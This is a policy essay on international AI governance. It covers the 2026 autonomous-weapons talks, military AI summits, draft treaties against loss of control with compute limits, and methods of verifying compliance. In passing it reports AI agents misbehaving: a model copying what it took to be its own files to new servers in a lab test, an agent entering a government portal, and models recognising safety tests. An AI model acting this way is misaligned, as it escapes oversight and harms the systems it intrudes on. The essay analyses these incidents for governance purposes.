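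Governments disagree about which autonomous weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a stricter first tier. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly.

Much of the negotiation was about single words that would affect which weapons the rules covered. Bruun and colleagues recount that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of these weapons, while most states feared that this would leave out weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets. Most others thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow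 the scope too much.

### What states agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a text by consensus. Its central passage describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that combines weapons and technological components and can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

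In the EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari argues that this leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which excluded equipment that a weapon could work without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text only requires them to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so the "system" could change from one attack to the next. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the new wording meant the same as the old.

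The text also confirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance. It lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The chair called it "a monumental result" when he presented it to the parties the following week, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

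Many delegations at that session were less enthusiastic. Brazil complained that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, or recognised that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, names the United States and Russia as the countries that proposed late changes and deletions. Two diplomats told her that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position. Still, Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the text sufficient for starting treaty negotiations.

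### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The main question at the convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was whether to start those negotiations. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed drafting a binding protocol within a year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested finishing by 2028 instead. Russia stalled the conference on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

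*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal changed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same plan, but with weaker alternatives to "negotiate" and "protocol" in square brackets |
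| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would largely specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether the result should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that the parties had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

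The United States and Russia argue that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The United States prefers voluntary guidance on how to apply that law. Russia told the September session that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions, that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. China supported developing rules by consensus but did not ask for a treaty.

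The legal argument has some merit, because deliberate attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks are already illegal whatever weapon is used. But commanders can only apply those rules if they can predict fairly well what the weapon will do. This is why Brazil wanted the text to mention predictability, and removing that mention weakens the claim that existing law is enough. Both opponents also have a military motive, since they are developing such weapons and want fewer restrictions on them.

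### Would another forum do better?

Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of the convention. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urges frustrated states to take the matter to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", an apparent reference to the UN General Assembly. Every UN member has a seat there, and no country has a veto. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

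The General Assembly has adopted a treaty by majority vote before, after consensus failed. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text within a week.

States could also start negotiations within the weapons convention under its article 8, which lets a majority of the parties convene a conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the required majority at 65 and counts 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Panama mentioned this option in September. It might not remove the veto entirely, because article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus.

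Governments that want a treaty have nevertheless been reluctant to negotiate one in another forum. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that using several forums would deepen divisions. Singapore said that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would hardly be effective. The landmine treaty offers evidence for both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and five members that border Russia have recently left. But its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, which they probably would not have done if they had waited for consensus.

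### The military AI summits

States have also tried non-binding texts on military AI in general, covering uses such as planning and intelligence as well as weapons. They have done this mainly through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. China and the United States both endorsed the declaration from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the second text, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and China and the United States did not, according to Hiebert.

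The major military powers did not stay involved, even though the texts were non-binding. The third text was meant to put the earlier principles into practice, which may have made it harder to sign. It also came after a change of US government. Hiebert suggests that middle powers should keep developing a code of conduct so that it exists if the larger powers become interested again.

### Who decides on nuclear use

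The Seoul text included a promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, but two months later, on 16 November 2024, President Xi met President Biden in Lima and both affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to this in 2022. Russia joined neither statement. In his 2025 report, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any such decision.

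The Lima statement is valuable because it came from two rivals and concerned the most dangerous decision either could make. But it is very narrow, because it does not define human control, provide for any checks or restrict the use of AI in warning systems and military advice. A president could keep full control of the decision and still base it on an AI system's error, such as the false intelligence about a Chinese ship that a chatbot generated in September 2026.

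Human oversight helps most when the person has time and some reason to doubt the machine. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve many more, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He correctly reported a false alarm. If AI systems had combined the satellite data with other sources and presented him with a single high-confidence assessment, he might have had less reason to doubt it. A stronger agreement would therefore protect independent sources of warning and a minimum time for the decision, as well as the president's right to make it.

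The Shenzhen agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military decisions covers more decisions than the Lima statement. But it seems to be a weaker commitment, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

### Lessons for civilian AI

The weapons talks show how much bargaining power a consensus rule gives a state that prefers no agreement. The pro-treaty majority kept making concessions through the last night to keep Russia and the United States on board, while Russia could wait. A civilian AI agreement could avoid this by letting a majority start negotiations, though the countries with the most important developers might then stay out. Their absence would do more harm to limits on frontier training than to a network for incident warnings.

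Autonomous weapons were hard to define partly because governments already owned weapons that a broad definition might cover. Negotiators on AI might do better to define an event than a type of system. For example, a duty to report when an AI agent enters another government's network would not require governments to agree on when an AI system counts as autonomous. It would also give them less reason to object, since they don't want to preserve accidental intrusions as they do their weapons.

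The talks have made little progress on verification. An inspector examining a drone can't tell whether its software requires a person to approve each attack, and the owner could change the software after the inspector leaves. Traceability would at least have helped investigators reconstruct an attack afterwards. Counting the chips used for AI training might be easier, but checking how an AI agent behaves would raise much the same problem as inspecting a drone.

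The political lesson may transfer less well. Armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to be useful, but no government benefits when a company's agent accidentally gets into a foreign ministry's computer systems. Governments would give up less by accepting rules on isolating tests and reporting escapes than by accepting a weapons ban. In this respect, such rules are more like the warning agreements of the Cold War.

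Limits on the models themselves would be much harder to separate from military interests. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon set out plans to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", Hiebert reports. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models were reliable enough. A treaty that restricted how capable or independent civilian models may become would also restrict the Pentagon's suppliers, so the United States might resist it for the same reasons it resisted a weapons treaty in Geneva.

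## What would a treaty against loss of control forbid?

Governments have not begun negotiating limits on how capable or independent civilian AI models may become, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several proposals. Most would restrict the training of new models, because training gives a model its abilities and requires large amounts of hardware, which governments can find more easily than an AI agent that has escaped human control.

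### Five proposals

A researcher at the AI company Conjecture wrote a complete treaty text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It would ban any AI system that took more than a fixed amount of compute to build. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI, published a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft uses the same limit but adds rules on chips and research. Its purpose is to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody can build it safely.

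Other proposals are less drastic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let training continue unless tests showed that a model was too dangerous. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes agreeing on general principles first and specific bans later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asks governments to prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI.

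| Proposal | What it would forbid | Threshold | When the ban would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Developing, using or possessing systems above the limit, and any human-level AI | 10²⁴ FLOP, with safety rules from 10²¹ | When an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely |
| Scher and colleagues | New training above the limit, large unregistered chip clusters and some AI research | 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²² | When the United States and China both agree |
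| Scholefield and colleagues | Further development of a model that public testers judge too dangerous | A compute level that AI safety institutes would set | Presumably when the testers are satisfied with the model |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity | A level of risk, with no number | When sufficient safety measures exist |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours that governments agree are unacceptable | None based on compute | No end date |

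The two drafts with the same limit would treat existing models differently. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Miotti's draft would require states to ban possession of all of them, so anyone who had downloaded one would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues' draft would let people keep using them and would ban only new training.

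CIGI's approach is based on environmental treaties. Countries first join a framework convention with broad aims and then negotiate protocols, which are additional treaties with detailed duties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues list nine possible protocols, ranging from access to AI to its military use. Their safety protocol could sort AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk. The levels have no numerical thresholds, so negotiators would still have to settle the most contentious question, which is where to draw the lines between them.

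A framework convention is easier to join than a ban, but the bans may never follow. Countries adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits just two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding emission targets did not take effect until 2005. To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a hybrid: a convention with a wide scope that also contains specific obligations on issues where states already agree. It would list the planned protocols from the start, with timetables for negotiating them. Incident warnings and safe testing would be the obvious candidates for early obligations on loss of control.

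### The November 2025 draft, article by article

Articles I and II of the draft by Scher and colleagues commit every member not to develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft sets limits on things that inspectors can count. It treats any developer who trains a model above those limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

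Article III gives the United States and China joint control of the agreement, supported by a technical body. Article IV sets the limits on training:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, though the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.
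- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Article V would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip, or with other chips that have more total speed or memory than that, to house them in a registered and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to run existing models.

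Under Articles VI and VII, inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check what registered chips were being used for. Article VIII restricts research. Articles IX to XIII cover inspections, whistleblowers, disputes, enforcement and tests of newly trained models. The enforcement measures include military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

Article XV makes the agreement unlimited in duration, and under Article XIV only the United States and China together can amend it. Either could therefore keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if the other thought the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the ban, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years, but do not include them in the treaty text.

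A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government that left in order to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

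The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low by current standards. It is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The agreement would therefore prevent developers from training replacements of the same size for models that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and an overshoot might be irreversible. They point out that earlier arms agreements also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for instance, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

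### How a compute limit wears out

The limit on unregistered chips supports the limit on training, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large amount of computing. Suppose that each unregistered chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and that 40% of this capacity is used, giving 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand chips would then take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, while sixteen would take about five years.

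Scher and colleagues make assumptions that favor the cheat more. They assume that the cheat uses less precise arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast, and runs the chips at 50% of their peak speed. On those figures, 1,000 chips need 12 days and 16 chips need two years.

These times also shrink as developers find better training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed for a given level of capability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in about 25 months.

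| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% useful work | 10²⁴ FLOP on the draft's assumptions | Same capability with a tenth of the compute, at 40% | The same, on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 3 days | About 1 day |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | 6 months | 10 weeks |

A project that is hopeless for a cheat with 16 chips could thus become practical in about two years. Honest developers would also benefit, because a model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would by then need only 10²³, and they could train it with permission. After a little over four years it would need 10²², and they could train it without permission.

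Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators might have little warning of another such advance.

To keep its original strength, a treaty would have to lower its compute limit by two thirds every year. Miotti proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either government could therefore weaken the agreement by refusing to approve changes to the limit.

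Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Article VIII of their proposed treaty covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal.

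The nearest American precedent for a research ban is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is feasible partly because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But training methods are harder to separate from civilian work than bomb designs are. If a hospital's researchers find a way to train a diagnostic model with half the compute, the same method might well work for a general-purpose model.

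### Pausing only after a failed test

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would use a compute threshold only to determine which models need testing. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine every model above it at intervals during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Separate auditors would check the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, including a risk of loss of control, the government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and unlike some earlier proposals, it would make no exception for an international laboratory.

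This would restrict AI development much less than a general halt if most models turned out to be safe. The exact compute threshold would also matter less. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international rules would start regulation at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. If a threshold only triggers tests, setting it too low wastes some of the testers' time, whereas under a ban it would block useful models.

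The weakness is in the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Even a bad result can be ambiguous, because a model that answers difficult biology questions might still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Tests for loss of control have the added problem that models can often recognise them.

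Much would therefore depend on whether testers had to prove that a model was dangerous or developers had to prove that it was safe. After an inconclusive test, training would continue under the first rule but stop under the second. With present methods, most tests of the largest models might be inconclusive. In its October review of Anthropic, METR judged the risk low but the evidence inadequate, so Anthropic could have continued under the first rule but perhaps not under the second. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards the second, since they say the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk.

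Each institute might also be limited to examining models developed in its own country, because the tests need access to secrets. Governments would then have to accept each other's results. The United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to do the same for American models.

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for a failed test. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. Supporters of a conditional treaty can reply that governments are more likely to act on a clear test result than on a forecast. Scholefield and colleagues themselves think people may respond only to evidence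 of concrete harm, so they also want mandatory incident reports.

### Red lines and their deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. By mid-2026 its supporters included more than 300 prominent people, among them 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computing. The campaign offers examples of red lines without committing itself to particular ones. Two of the examples concern loss of control. One would prohibit AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission. The other would prohibit systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose meaningful control over them.

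The campaign presents its ban on self-replication as a rule on behaviour, but the wording covers any system "capable of replicating", even one that never does. A strict reading might already cover the model that copied what it took to be its own files to new servers in a laboratory test. A looser reading would cover only a system that can rent computers, keep itself running and avoid removal. Negotiators would have to choose between a strict version that might ban many current agents and a loose one that might apply only when it was too late to stop the system.

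The campaign asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. It suggested that countries endorse some initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February and define them further at the UN's Geneva meeting in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would begin them. Governments did not agree on any red line for loss of control at either meeting. In July the digital rights group GPD (2026) was still calling on governments to commit to red lines, and its examples were mainly about surveillance and manipulation. By early December there was no sign of an agreement. Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, since the United States opposes global rules.

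The campaign made some progress. It involved diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in its first six months. The same six areas of risk came up at every workshop, including loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons. But people can agree on a list of subjects and still disagree on what to ban, as negotiators at the weapons talks in Geneva have for more than a decade.

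### Compute, capability or behaviour

The Medicare case is a useful test of the different rules if we suppose that each was in force before OpenAI trained the model that entered the Australian portal in June 2026.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the intrusion? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on compute | Yes, because the model almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP | It would also have stopped every harmless model of that size |
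| A limit on capability | Only if testers had found the model too dangerous | Good tests for this kind of behaviour may not exist |
| A red line on self-replication | No, because the model is not known to have copied itself | It misses serious conduct that nobody put on the list |
| A ban on entering foreign government systems | No, but the breach would have been clear | Somebody has to detect it first |

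A rule on behaviour is the easiest to justify because it forbids only the harm itself. But no company can guarantee compliance, so the treaty would have to specify the precautions companies must take. Compute can be measured in advance, even if nobody understands the model, but it is a crude measure of danger, especially when developers improve a model after training or run it for longer on each problem.

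A treaty could combine these rules. The amount of compute developers use could determine which of them must test their models, and the test results could determine what those models may do. Breaking a ban on entering foreign systems could trigger an immediate report and a pause. This combination would be less protective than a halt if superintelligence is close, but it would give up fewer benefits if the worst fears are wrong.

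### The case against a halt

A halt would give up the benefits of better general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept this, but point out that people could keep using today's models and that work on narrow systems could continue. These would make up for only part of the loss. The halt could last decades, and a patient whose disease is too complex for current models might wait that long for a better model.

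Their main argument is that no other field would tolerate a 10% chance of human extinction. Experts dispute the figure. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task, so most saw a smaller one. Still, even a 1% chance would justify great sacrifices if a halt removed it. It is less clear whether a halt would remove the danger or drive the work into secret projects. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to either accept the risk that a secret project succeeds or abandon the agreement and take the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

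Critics could also object that the treaty concentrates power. Two governments would decide who may train large models, which chips leave the factory and what researchers may publish. They could reject changes proposed by other members, and countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members. Pakistan's fear of "gatekeeping" would be well founded. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if somebody could soon build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, but much weaker if superintelligence is far off, because the new surveillance powers would take effect immediately.

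Cheating is a serious problem, though the low limit helps. A thousand hidden chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a month, but the resulting model would probably be no more dangerous than models that were public in 2025. With the same methods, those chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, or three years on the draft's assumptions, so inspectors would have years to find them.

A state that cheated openly could move much faster. If it expelled the inspectors and seized 100,000 registered chips, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days on the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories, which might extend that time to a decade or more, but decided against it because existing models are useful and they expect other countries to intervene quickly. Their treaty therefore depends on a credible threat of force between nuclear powers,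 which is probably its least attractive feature.

Open-weight models make any halt harder. The data scientist Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. By the time a treaty took effect, people would probably have downloaded models close to the frontier. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, but try to stop anyone from improving them substantially. However, their limit on further training is only 10²³ FLOP, which 16 unregistered chips could reach in six months, or in ten weeks on the draft's assumptions. A hidden group could break this rule far sooner than the rule against training a new model.

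Because the gap is small, a country would also gain little by stopping alone. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They thought a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

Scher and colleagues' draft would let existing models keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assessment may already be out of date. In November 2026, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If running models can find better training methods, a ban on human research will not keep the compute limit stable. Inspectors would also have to know what the models were working on, and Scher and colleagues say it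 is unclear how hard that would be.

Some people would accept a shorter halt and use AI systems to solve alignment during it. Scher and colleagues consider this a gamble, because the early systems may not be good enough and better ones may be too dangerous to trust with the problem. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. A treaty with a fixed term and an option to renew would be easier to sign, but each government would have a reason to prepare for the race that would follow when it expired.

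### How much support is there?

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The break-ins of 2026 brought the idea into legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. On the same day, Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty, urged governments not to wait for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent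 AI While We Still Can* (2026).

American policy is much closer to testing than to a ban. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls tests before release the strongest point of agreement between governments. But President Trump's June 2026 executive order only plans a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it rejects compulsory licences. The conditional treaty would need to make those tests compulsory, start them during training and give somebody the power to stop the training.

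Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement lacks political support and outline gradual steps towards it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and secure communication channels, later notify each other before large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The planned incident channel would be one of the early steps, but neither government appears to have offered advance notice of training runs.

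## How could countries check that others obey?

Advance notice of a training run is of little use unless the other government can check it. A government that limits its own developers will want proof that its rival is doing the same. But if it let foreign inspectors examine everything on its computers, it would give away valuable models and perhaps military secrets. Governments therefore need ways to confirm specific facts, such as whether a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, while learning very little else. They could begin today by sending inspectors and counting chips. Most of the devices that would show what the chips are doing still need years of work, and none can show that a model will obey people.

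### Four ways to cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each state declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. A state could then cheat in four ways:

1. It gives a false account of a training run or of how it uses a model.
2. It gives a true account and hopes nobody notices that the work breaks a rule.
3. It does extra, undeclared work in a declared data centre.
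4. It uses a data centre that it has not declared.

A state that wants to cheat needs only one method to work, and it will probably pick the one that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, a state that uses a hidden data centre faces a 30% risk of being caught, and better checks on declared data centres would not change that risk.

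### Following the chips

A hidden data centre needs chips, and new chips are fairly easy to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the parts. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

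Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI had identified the sites of just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities.

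The United States already has a reason to track AI chips, because it wants to stop smugglers from taking them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that the government could introduce in about a year. In one, officials pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time.

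Another check uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip should be no more than 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The method can't find a chip that is still in its box, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

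The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on the location of exported chips. An industry association called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, though Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to impose a requirement. It also accepts periodic audits as one way to comply, but Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an audit they expected.

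A treaty would need more than a tracking system that runs on Nvidia's servers, because China would want to track American chips too and would be unlikely to rely on those servers.

### Looking for hidden data centres

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is easy to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this evidence becomes weaker at smaller sites. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

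| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, as the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records help somewhat, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so they can be mistaken for data centres.

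These figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state that disguised its site could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce the limits in the strictest treaty drafts. These estimates rest on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

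### Sending inspectors

Once governments know where a data centre is, they can send inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspections could start immediately if states let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits.

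Counting hardware is less reliable than it sounds. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check who is showing them round and whether the machines work.

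Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones, but a state could use AI to fake the video. An inspector can make this harder by making unexpected requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Even genuine video of a working chip doesn't show what the chip is computing.

### What are the chips doing?

One solution is for the chips to keep their own records. Some already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. Baker and colleagues suggest using both to produce signed certificates of which code and data went into a model. In a related pilot with Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute used the technology to run confidential safety tests.

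These features are not secure enough to convince a rival state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Manufacturers often cannot fix such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed.

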